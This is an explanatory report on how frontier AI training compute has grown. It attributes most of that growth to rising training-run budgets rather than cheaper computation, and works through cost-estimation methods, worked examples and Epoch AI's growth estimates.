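# Rising budgets as the main driver of growth in frontier AI training compute

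## Training runs, computation and what a run's budget pays for

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train their largest models in long computations on thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated that these computations grew four- to fivefold a year, based on models released up to May 2024. Developers have spent more on each computation and each dollar has bought more computation, but most of the growth has come from higher spending.

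### What a training run is

A model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training run is the continuous computation that sets them. The developer's software takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The software measures the error of the predictions, called the loss, and calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce it. It makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. The finished model keeps the parameter values it has when the run ends.

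All of this work consists of additions and multiplications, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations (floating point is the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). A model's training compute is the number of these operations in its training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Two of these compute the prediction, and four compute the changes to the parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3×10²³ FLOP, so by this rule the run processed a little under 300 billion tokens. Epoch AI also estimates 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5×10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and about 5×10²⁶ for xAI's later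 Grok 4. A model counts as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released.

FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Nvidia's H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, as are the TPUs that Google designs for itself. The H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would need some 640 years to complete GPT-4's training, and real runs reach only a fraction of the peak because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of accelerators, linked by fast networking into a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

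Developers want more compute because its effect is unusually easy to predict. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 if the developer chooses the model size well. Tenfold compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. Such regularities, known as scaling laws, are fits to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading them as universal theorems, since the slope can differ between experimental regimes. But a developer who trusts the fit knows roughly how much a larger run will lower the loss before paying for it.

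### Budgets, prices and shares of growth

Every estimate of what drives the growth in compute rests on one identity:

training compute = run budget × computation bought per dollar

The run budget is the money spent on the computation of one training run. By definition, the run's computation equals this budget times the computation each dollar buys. For a rented chip, computation per dollar is the chip's peak speed, times its utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves), times 3,600 seconds per hour, divided by the hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation to convert FLOP into dollars, with utilisation mostly between 15% and 35% and rents between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2.00 an hour, one dollar buys about 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP on an H100, and $40 million buys about 1.8×10²⁵.

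Suppose that a year later the developer spends $96 million, 2.4 times as much, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations. The new run uses about 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.4 × 1.4 = 3.36 times as much as the old one. Because yearly growth factors multiply rather than add, it is awkward to say how much of the growth each one explains.

The budget rose by 140% and computation per dollar by 40%. These increases add up to 180%, but compute rose by 236% because the extra dollars also bought computation at the new, better rate. The additional 56 percentage points belong to neither factor alone. The budget accounts for 59% of the increase in compute if its growth is counted before the fall in price, and 83% if it is counted after.

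Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 2.4 is 1.26 doublings and a factor of 1.4 is 0.49 of a doubling, which together make the 1.75 doublings in 3.36. The budget's share is 1.26 / 1.75, or about 72%. This is its log share, the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. The log share doesn't depend on the order of the changes or, if both factors keep up their pace, on the length of the period. Over two years at the same pace, the budget's log share is still 72%, whereas its share in the first calculation, with the budget raised before the price falls, drops from 59% to 46%.

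A log share divides growth among factors but does not identify causes. If cheaper chips lead a developer to spend more, the extra spending still counts toward the budget's share.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page of statistics, attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer runs and better chips. Only better chips raise the computation that a dollar buys. More chips cost more money, and so do longer runs, since a cluster that works for six months instead of three uses twice as many chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). According to Epoch AI, the length of runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which the identity therefore counts as growth of the budget.

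Computation per dollar is hard for outsiders to observe, so researchers usually measure price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. They assume that the hardware's utilisation and useful life do not change much. If engineers keep their chips busier, a dollar buys more operations even though price-performance has not changed.

### Three meanings of cost

The $40 million in the example is the estimate for GPT-4 in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It is an amortised cost, which covers the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus energy. In the same study, the acquisition cost, which is the full price of buying the cluster, is $800 million. Journalists often don't specify which of the two they mean when they report the cost of an AI model.

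A chip is still useful after a training run but worth less, because better chips have come onto the market. Amortisation charges the run for the value that the chips lose while it uses them. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, in line with past improvement in price-performance, so it keeps about 72% of its value after one year. They approximate the loss during a run as the value of a chip at the start of the run, times the chip-hours, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, times 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of ten). Training a model for 90 days on a new $1 billion cluster therefore has an amortised cost of about $80 million, before electricity. The cluster's value includes the servers around the chips and about 23% more for the network that connects them.

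Acquisition cost, unlike amortised cost, measures how much capital a would-be competitor must raise before it can start and how much an owner stands to lose if the model fails. For the models Cottier and colleagues examined, it was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost. The ratio depends on how old the hardware is when the run begins and how long the run lasts.

The cloud rental price is the simplest to calculate: chip-hours times the hourly rent. It averaged about twice the amortised cost, and Cottier and colleagues regard it as too high for most frontier models, whose developers own their hardware or have private agreements on price. For a company that does rent, however, the rental price is the actual expense. OpenAI owned little hardware in 2024, and for GPT-4.5 the estimates of cluster size, run length and rent give about $130 million if all three are at the low end and $1.2 billion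 if all three are at the high end. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but outsiders' estimates for a single run are typically this uncertain.

The choice of cost measure affects growth rates less than levels. If the cloud price is always twice the amortised cost, both grow at the same rate, and the budget's log share of compute growth is the same under either measure. Changes in run length are an exception. Running the same cluster for twice as long doubles the amortised cost but leaves the acquisition cost unchanged, so an identity built on acquisition cost needs running time as a separate factor. From here on, a run budget means amortised cost unless a source measures it another way.

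### What the run budget leaves out

A run's budget covers only the final run. It excludes earlier work such as small runs to test ideas, trial runs at growing scale, failed runs, and the generation of artificial training data. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on computation for research and development (R&D). Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's total of about $5 billion in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market prospectuses disclosed their R&D spending on compute. OpenAI's total is the least reliable of the three because it is based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. Denain and Wu also point out that their analysis compares spending rather than FLOP. Experiments keep chips less busy than final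 runs do, so final runs could account for a larger share of the FLOP.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller gap, with total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Part of the difference is that they estimated compute for one model, while the OpenAI figure covers a whole year of research, including work that never led to a release. Even so, growth in run budgets could differ from growth in total spending on AI development if experiments grow faster or slower than final runs. The data cover only three companies for roughly one year each, which is not enough to tell whether that has happened.

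Staff costs are also omitted, and they are large. Cottier and colleagues estimate that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost, including equity, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's replication of GPT-3). They worked from the contributor lists in the technical papers and had to guess what share of their time each person gave, so the range is rough. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025.

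Cottier and colleagues also exclude the cost of buying training data and of the data centre around the cluster. The building, its cooling and its power supply are a large expense. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and servers make up only 60% of the cost of owning and running one.

Developers also need computation after a training run, to answer users' queries. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic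 does not disclose how it divides that sum, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it paid for final training runs. In accounts like these, "compute" means spending on chips, data centres and power, whereas training compute is a number of operations.

### The finding and the question behind it

Budgets for training runs have grown roughly 2 to 3.5 times a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, so most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. The figures Epoch AI listed in November 2026 put annual growth at 3.5 times for training cost and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 5, although the three series do not all cover the same years.

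Growth from better chips requires another improvement of similar size each year, while growth from spending requires the budget itself to multiply. At 2.4 times a year, the $96 million in the example becomes $230 million after one year and $553 million after two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are already planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. It is unclear whether growth from spending can last as long as growth from better chips.

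## Estimates of what frontier training runs cost and how fast the cost has grown

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so figures for the growth of run budgets rest on outsiders' estimates for individual runs. The most detailed set comes from Cottier and colleagues, who covered 41 frontier models and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Their method is simple enough to work through by hand, but developers of the largest models keep most of the inputs secret.

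### How Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of a run

The study started with the 796 models then in Epoch AI's database of notable machine learning models. It kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. Of these, 41 were frontier models, based on a cut-off of ten models. Cut-offs of three, five or twenty gave similar growth rates.

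Cottier and colleagues collected 142 historical prices for 24 types of accelerator, of which 52 were purchase prices and 90 were cloud rents. For each GPU, they used the earliest purchase price they could find. They then added the cost of the rest of the server, which includes ordinary processors, memory and links between the chips. For three Nvidia chips, they could compare the price of a complete eight-chip server with the price of eight loose chips, and the server cost between 1.54 and 1.69 times as much. They applied the average, 1.64, to all the other chips. They also added 23% for the network, based on an estimate that it makes up 19% of a cluster's cost.

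Two formulas then give the value that the hardware loses during the run:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

amortised hardware cost = start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 (that is, 0.14 × ln 10)

The acquisition cost per chip includes the chip's share of the server and network costs. The chip's age is the time from when a buyer could have the hardware to the start of training. For GPUs, the hardware is assumed to be available 90 days after the chip went on sale.

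The second formula treats the loss as linear, which gives 32% over a full year, while the exact exponential loss is 28%. This gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, and it is even smaller for most runs, which last far less than a year. The linear version needs only chip-hours, which outsiders can often estimate without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run, for example by dividing training compute by the speed that the chips reach in practice.

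Cottier and colleagues also include the cost of energy. They multiply chip-hours by the server's rated power per chip, then by the average share of that power the server draws (75% for GPUs, 43% for TPUs). They add 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution, and multiply the total by that year's average industrial electricity price.

### A worked example

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from the international research project BigScience, is a convenient case because its developers reported that the final training run used 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s.

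An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by the chip's server factor of 1.66 gives $24,900, and adding 23% for the network gives about $30,600. The A100 went on sale in May 2020, so by the 90-day rule a buyer could have it in August. BLOOM's training began some 1.6 years later, in March 2022, when a chip would have kept 10^(−0.14 × 1.6), or 60%, of its value, about $18,300. The run used 1,161,261 chip-hours, or 132.6 chip-years. Multiplying 132.6 by the yearly depreciation rate of 0.32 and by $18,300 gives a hardware cost of roughly $780,000.

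Energy averages 9% of the total across the models in the study. If that share holds for BLOOM, energy adds close to $80,000, for a total of about $860,000. Cottier and colleagues give the total as $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another.

These estimates could be compared with independent figures for only two models. BigScience's BLOOM project cost about €3 million including experiments, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies about $1.2 million for that run. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook records $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, against an amortised estimate of $0.7 million and a cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million. The amortised estimate is about a third too low for BLOOM and 65% too low for OPT-175B. Two models are too few to establish a bias, but they give some reason to think the amortised method underestimates costs.

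### The growth rates

Cottier and colleagues estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date. The slope for amortised cost is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means cost grew 2.4 times a year, doubling every nine months. They did the same for other measures of cost.

| Measure of cost | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
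| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4× | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| The same, leaving out models trained on TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud rental price | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

Published figures for the same study differ slightly. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarised the paper's first version, which covered 45 models and reported a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 and growth of 2.6 times a year by cloud prices.

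Publication date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of amortised cost, and the costs of models from the same year can differ more than tenfold. In Epoch AI's table of run costs, the entries for 2023 range from $2 million for InternLM, a Chinese language model, to $40 million for GPT-4. The growth rate describes the frontier as a group and does not reliably predict the cost of the next model.

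GPT-4 was the most expensive run in the sample, ahead of Gemini Ultra at $30 million. On average, accelerator chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Much of this split reflects assumptions, because Cottier and colleagues gave every cluster the same network share and based the server share on three price comparisons.

Staff account for 29% to 49% of development cost across the four models examined, or 19% to 33% if equity is excluded. Their share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the cost of hardware for all of the development work rose from $4 million to $90 million, so spending on staff must have grown about as fast as spending on hardware. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284 over the same three and a half years. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because Google's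 paper credits 941 people and partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply.

### How far the weak inputs could mislead

Cottier and colleagues give each amortised cost estimate a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times its value for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. That range is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4's run and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra's.

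The growth rate is much more certain than the costs themselves. An error that affects every model alike, such as a wrong surcharge for servers, moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Errors that vary at random from model to model widen the confidence interval. Only an error that drifts over the years distorts the slope, and the drift must be large to change it substantially. If the estimates were right in 2016 but had drifted to half the true cost by the end of 2023, correcting them would raise growth from 2.4 to about 2.6 times a year.

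The price of Google's TPU chips is the input most likely to matter, since 19 of the 41 models Cottier and colleagues analyzed were trained on TPUs. Google rents out TPUs but does not sell them, so they had to estimate a purchase price. For a low estimate, they scaled down the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 in proportion to speed and adjusted it for the date. For a high estimate, they used the price of a GPU with similar performance. For the 2021 TPU v4, the two estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, and they used the geometric mean, $5,176. The same method gave a price near $5,000 for every TPU generation.

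Using the high figure would more than double the cost of Google's runs and put Gemini Ultra near $70 million. It would affect the growth rate less, because the high figure is about twice the mean for all four TPU generations, and raising all of Google's costs by the same factor changes the growth rate only if its models cluster at one end of the period. The rise to 3.0 when TPUs are excluded is therefore probably due as much to which developers are in the sample as to errors in TPU prices. Google gets its computation cheaply. By the figures in Epoch AI's table, a dollar spent on Gemini Ultra bought about three times as many operations as a dollar spent on GPT-4. The 3.0 rate is more relevant to developers that buy chips on the market, while 2.4 describes the frontier including Google.

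Undisclosed chip counts cause the largest error in individual estimates. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hour estimates accurate to within a factor of three and their GPU prices to within a factor of two. Where a developer didn't disclose training time, they assumed the median of the known values, about 33 days, to work out how old the chips were. When they varied the purchase and training start dates, average costs changed by −4% to +10% and the growth rate stayed the same.

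Those tests do not check the chip-hours themselves. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omits both the hardware and the training compute, so outsiders have to rely on press reports and leaks. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a training compute estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30. When chip-hours are calculated from such an estimate, any error in the compute carries over to the cost. If analysts have systematically overestimated the compute of recent models, they have overstated the growth of both compute and budgets.

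The choice of depreciation rate has little effect on the cost estimates. This matters because the method could be criticized as circular. Cottier and colleagues took the rate of 0.14 from the historical improvement in GPU price-performance and used it to measure spending, which other analysts then compare with price-performance. A faster rate lowers the value of a chip at the start of training but raises the share of that value the run uses up, and the two effects partly cancel. In the BLOOM example, a rate of 0.10 would cut the hardware cost by 17% and a rate of 0.18 would raise it by 11%. Across all the models, Cottier and colleagues found average changes of −15% and +10%. Even a rate of 0.3 raised costs by only 30% and did not significantly change their growth.

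Cottier and colleagues held the rate constant over time in each of these tests, though it may well have increased. A shift from 0.14 to 0.18 over the eight years would add only about 10% to the latest costs, or roughly one percentage point of growth a year. The assumption of a constant rate matters more for early TPUs, because they used the same trend to get from the H100 of 2022 back to the first TPU of 2015, multiplying by 10.7.

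### The estimate of 2023

*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an earlier Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier, estimated that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56), or 3.1 times a year, across 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Among 25 "large-scale" systems since late 2015, they grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.1 to 0.4), or 1.6 times. The later study's figure of 2.4 times a year lies between these.

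Cottier's 2023 method was cruder. He divided each system's training compute by the number of operations a dollar would buy, assuming that chips last two years and run at 35% of their peak speed. He left out servers, networks and energy. For the main estimate, he took price-performance from a trend line, in which it doubled every two and a half years, rather than from the chips developers had used. The growth rate of cost is then roughly the growth rate of compute minus that of price-performance. Compute had grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.12, a difference of 0.58, and his regression gave 0.51. When he repeated the calculation with actual GPU prices for 48 systems trained on Nvidia GPUs, he got 0.44. His overall estimate of 0.49 is a weighted mixture of the two results.

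The cruder method explains why estimates of a run's cost differ, but not why estimates of cost growth differ, which is mostly due to the choice of models. GPT-3's estimated cost is $0.7 million using the trend line and $1.1 million using the price of its actual chips. Epoch AI's later table has $2 million, largely because adding servers and networking doubles the price of a chip.

The full 2023 sample includes many small academic systems. Its fitted line rises from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022, so the growth rate of 3.1 times a year describes the cost of a typical notable system, starting from a tiny base. In the large-scale sample, expensive early systems flatten the fitted line. Cottier chose systems that stood out above the general trend in compute, and some of the most extreme came early. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, cost an estimated $1.5 million,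 nearly four orders of magnitude above the trend at the time. No system in the data cost more until Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG and Google's PaLM, about four years later.

Cottier and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that selecting models by their distance from the trend gives a flatter trend than the alternatives. This method sets an artificial floor that excludes many early models. Ranking models by compute at the time of release avoids this problem.

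The estimates also differ because the 2023 study's data ended earlier. Its most expensive system was Google's Minerva, from June 2022, at $3.3 million. GPT-4 came out less than nine months later and cost about twelve times as much. Cottier had taken the slow growth in the cost of large-scale systems as a sign that spending would slow, and based a forecast to 2040 partly on it. His fitted line implied that a large-scale system would cost about $80 million at the start of 2030, with an interval from $6 million to $700 million. Two and a half years after he published the forecast, a single run had cost an estimated $500 million. The two studies' growth intervals overlap, since 0.4 orders of magnitude a year is a factor of 2.5, but the 2024 estimate is better supported in every respect.

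### Runs since 2024

The 2024 sample ends with models published in December 2023. Epoch AI has since extended it with cost estimates of the same kind, in 2023 dollars. The largest runs of recent years are listed below, with a few others for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | December 2019 | 6.7×10²² | $4 million |
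| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | $2 million |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10²⁴ | $3 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | $30 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | $500 million |

For more than a year after GPT-4, no model on the list cost clearly more to train. Llama 3.1 cost slightly more, and Mistral Large, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2 cost less. Grok 4 then cost ten times as much as Llama 3.1.

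Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training cost in two ways. The rental estimate multiplied the H100-hours by rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and the amortised estimate added chip depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both gave a median of $490 million, but they use the same number of chip-hours, so an error in that number would affect both. For earlier models, the rental estimate was on average twice the amortised one, whereas for Grok 4 the two are equal. Part of the difference in estimated cost between Grok 4 and GPT-4 could therefore come from this change in how the two measures relate rather than from higher spending.

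OpenAI disclosed so little about GPT-4.5 that estimates of its cost range from $130 million to $1.2 billion. In a later essay, Epoch AI estimated around $200 million for pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, and $2 million for post-training, the shorter stage that adapts it to its uses. Epoch AI's cost table omits GPT-4.5, which would rank second at $200 million.

Some estimates of training compute are based on reported costs. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI inferred from this that the training took between 1.1×10²⁵ and 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP. Converting that estimate back into dollars would therefore provide no independent evidence of the cost. Epoch AI had no such figure for Claude Opus 4, so it reasoned from the size of earlier Claude models and marked the result as speculative.

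The record for the largest training run also seems to have stopped rising. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database month by month, and by July 2026 that record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Over three and a third years, that is growth of about 2.0 times a year, which is below every estimate for the frontier since 2016, though not below the lower ends of their intervals.

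This could mean that budgets have grown more slowly, or that developers have disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the larger runs. Outsiders can't easily tell which. According to Epoch AI, new methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, have also changed how developers use compute. Since about September 2024, these methods have let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance by using more compute in post-training. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A company's newest model is therefore no longer a reliable guide to its largest budget.

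### Where the figure of 3.5 times a year comes from

Epoch AI gives no data, method or interval for the growth rate of 3.5x per year on its November 2026 trends page, and its page on training costs still gives 2.4x. The higher figure appears in a passage about the compute of frontier language models since 2020, so it probably refers to those models rather than to all frontier models since 2016.

The estimate of cost growth most likely comes from dividing growth in compute by growth in performance per dollar. If compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, costs grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's older estimate for price-performance, 1.35-fold a year, gives 3.7. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, used the same shortcut in Fortune (2024), where he described costs as roughly tripling each year because a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency partly offsets fourfold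 growth in compute (4 ÷ 1.3 is 3.1).

However, neither published rate gives exactly 3.5, and there are other ways to arrive at that number. Cottier and colleagues found that the price of a cluster grew 2.5 times a year, and Epoch AI estimates that run length grows 1.4 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.5. Unless Epoch AI publishes its working, the origin of the 3.5 figure can only be inferred, and it should not be treated as a measured rate like the 2.4.

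If the estimate that costs grow 3.5 times a year came from dividing compute growth by price-performance growth, multiplying it by price-performance growth returns the original figure of about five and doesn't confirm the estimate. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for annual compute growth, and the interval for price-performance growth is 1.25 to 1.47. If the two errors are independent, dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.0 to 4.6 times a year. That range includes 3.5 but not 2.4, so part of the gap between those two estimates must come from the different models and years they cover.

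The dollar estimates for single runs allow a rough test of the growth rate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, cost grew 250-fold in a little over five years, or 2.9 times a year. But five months before GPT-3, OpenAI had spent twice as much on OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Measured from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, cost grew 2.4 times a year. Projecting GPT-4's $40 million forward to July 2025 gives about $300 million at 2.4 times a year and about $730 million at 3.5 times. Grok 4's estimated $490 million lies between them, close to the projection for 3.0 times a year. The test cannot distinguish between the two rates, because the error on either model's cost is wider than the gap between the two projections.

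Hardware trends also imply that costs have risen, at a rate of 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown 1.69 times a year and the length of a run 1.53 times, so chip-hours have grown about 2.6 times a year. Speed per chip rose 1.41 times a year and performance per dollar 1.35 times, which implies that chips became about 4% more expensive each year. Many models lack data on at least one factor, and growth in chip count, run length and chip speed multiplies to 3.6 times a year, below Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2 for compute. If chip-hours accounted for the whole gap, costs would have grown 3.1 times a year.

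For the largest language models since 2020, cost growth of about three times a year fits the available evidence better than growth of 2.4 or 3.5 times. The case for this rate is weakest after Grok 4, because there are no dollar estimates for larger runs.

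## How much of the growth in compute is explained by spending

Estimates of how fast computation has become cheaper are based on chip prices, which are easier to observe than the cost of a training run. Combined with the growth in budgets, these estimates imply that spending accounts for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the growth in training compute. However, multiplying the growth in budgets by the growth in compute per dollar does not quite give the growth in training compute that researchers measure, and spending's share changes by up to 17 percentage points depending on how the difference is treated.

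### Price-performance up to 2023

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing lists of graphics chips into a dataset of 470 models that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It measured each chip's price-performance by dividing its peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew by a factor of 1.33 a year.

The estimated growth rate of price-performance depends on which chips are in the sample. Among the 26 chips in the dataset that researchers had used to train well-known machine learning models, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, a growth factor of 1.40 per year. Among the chips with the best price-performance in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years, a factor of 1.26 per year. Epoch AI preferred the rate for the whole dataset. It suspected that laboratories had moved toward better chips over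 time, which would make the rate for the 26 chips overstate how fast the technology improved.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on the accelerators that AI developers use, 33 of which had usable prices. For chips on sale, the researchers used the inflation-adjusted release price. For TPUs and other chips available only for rent, they subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin from Google's cloud price. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, growing by a factor of 1.38 a year (90% interval of 1.26 to 1.51). Cottier and colleagues used this rate, equal to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, to depreciate hardware.

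The usual range of 1.3 to 1.4 comes from these two studies, which both leave out a large gain because they track 32-bit performance. Over the past decade, developers have moved much of their training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and chip designers have added tensor cores, circuits that multiply large tables of such numbers very quickly. Epoch AI found that accelerators perform on average about 8 times as many 16-bit operations per second on their tensor cores as ordinary 32-bit operations, and the H100 about 15 times as many. Since the chip costs the same either way, a developer who switches gets several times more operations per dollar.

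According to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, 16-bit speed has grown steadily, by 36% a year, and tensor cores and new number formats have added further gains. Developers cannot keep switching to formats with fewer digits indefinitely, because a model trained with too few digits loses accuracy.

### Chip purchases since 2023

The earlier studies treat every chip model alike, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. In 2026, Epoch AI instead measured the performance per dollar of the AI chips that buyers bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

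performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Each sum covers 24 types of chip. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that does twice as many 16-bit operations as 32-bit ones gets the same score in both formats, so the measure excludes gains from using shorter numbers but includes gains from tensor cores. Prices are what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, except for Google's and Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI priced at what the two companies pay their manufacturers.

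The average compute bought per dollar is weighted by spending on each chip. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32.0 billion on Nvidia's GB300, $15.5 billion on its GB200 and $12.6 billion on everything else. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's. Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price, the GB300 provided 2.33 times as much compute per dollar, the GB200 1.76 times as much, and the other chips 3.01 times as much on average. The figure for the other chips is high because Google's and Amazon's chips are cheap for their owners. The weighted average for all chips is 2.32 times the H100's compute per dollar.

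| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

A log-linear fit to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

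The fitted rate depends heavily on where the data start and stop, because they contain one jump in three years. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three quarter years, or by a factor of 1.40 a year, which is the top of the older range. It is too early to say that price-performance has moved to a faster trend.

A comparison over a longer period supports the higher figure. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is growth of about 49% a year, with performance rising about 80% a year and price about 21%. But the P100 came out just before Nvidia introduced tensor cores, so the comparison includes a one-time gain.

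The figure of 1.49 is probably too high for training runs because it covers only the price of the accelerator card. Cards make up less than half of a run's amortised cost, and servers and networks may not have improved as quickly. An older series from Epoch AI avoids this problem by pricing each GPU as an eighth of a complete eight-chip server. The 2026 study also counts chips when the maker sells them, which is before they are used in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on H100s, so the largest runs up to early 2025 probably benefited little from the Blackwell gain.

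### How fast training compute has grown

Most estimates of growth in training compute come from Epoch AI's database, and they differ mainly in which models and years they cover.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3 to 5.2 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
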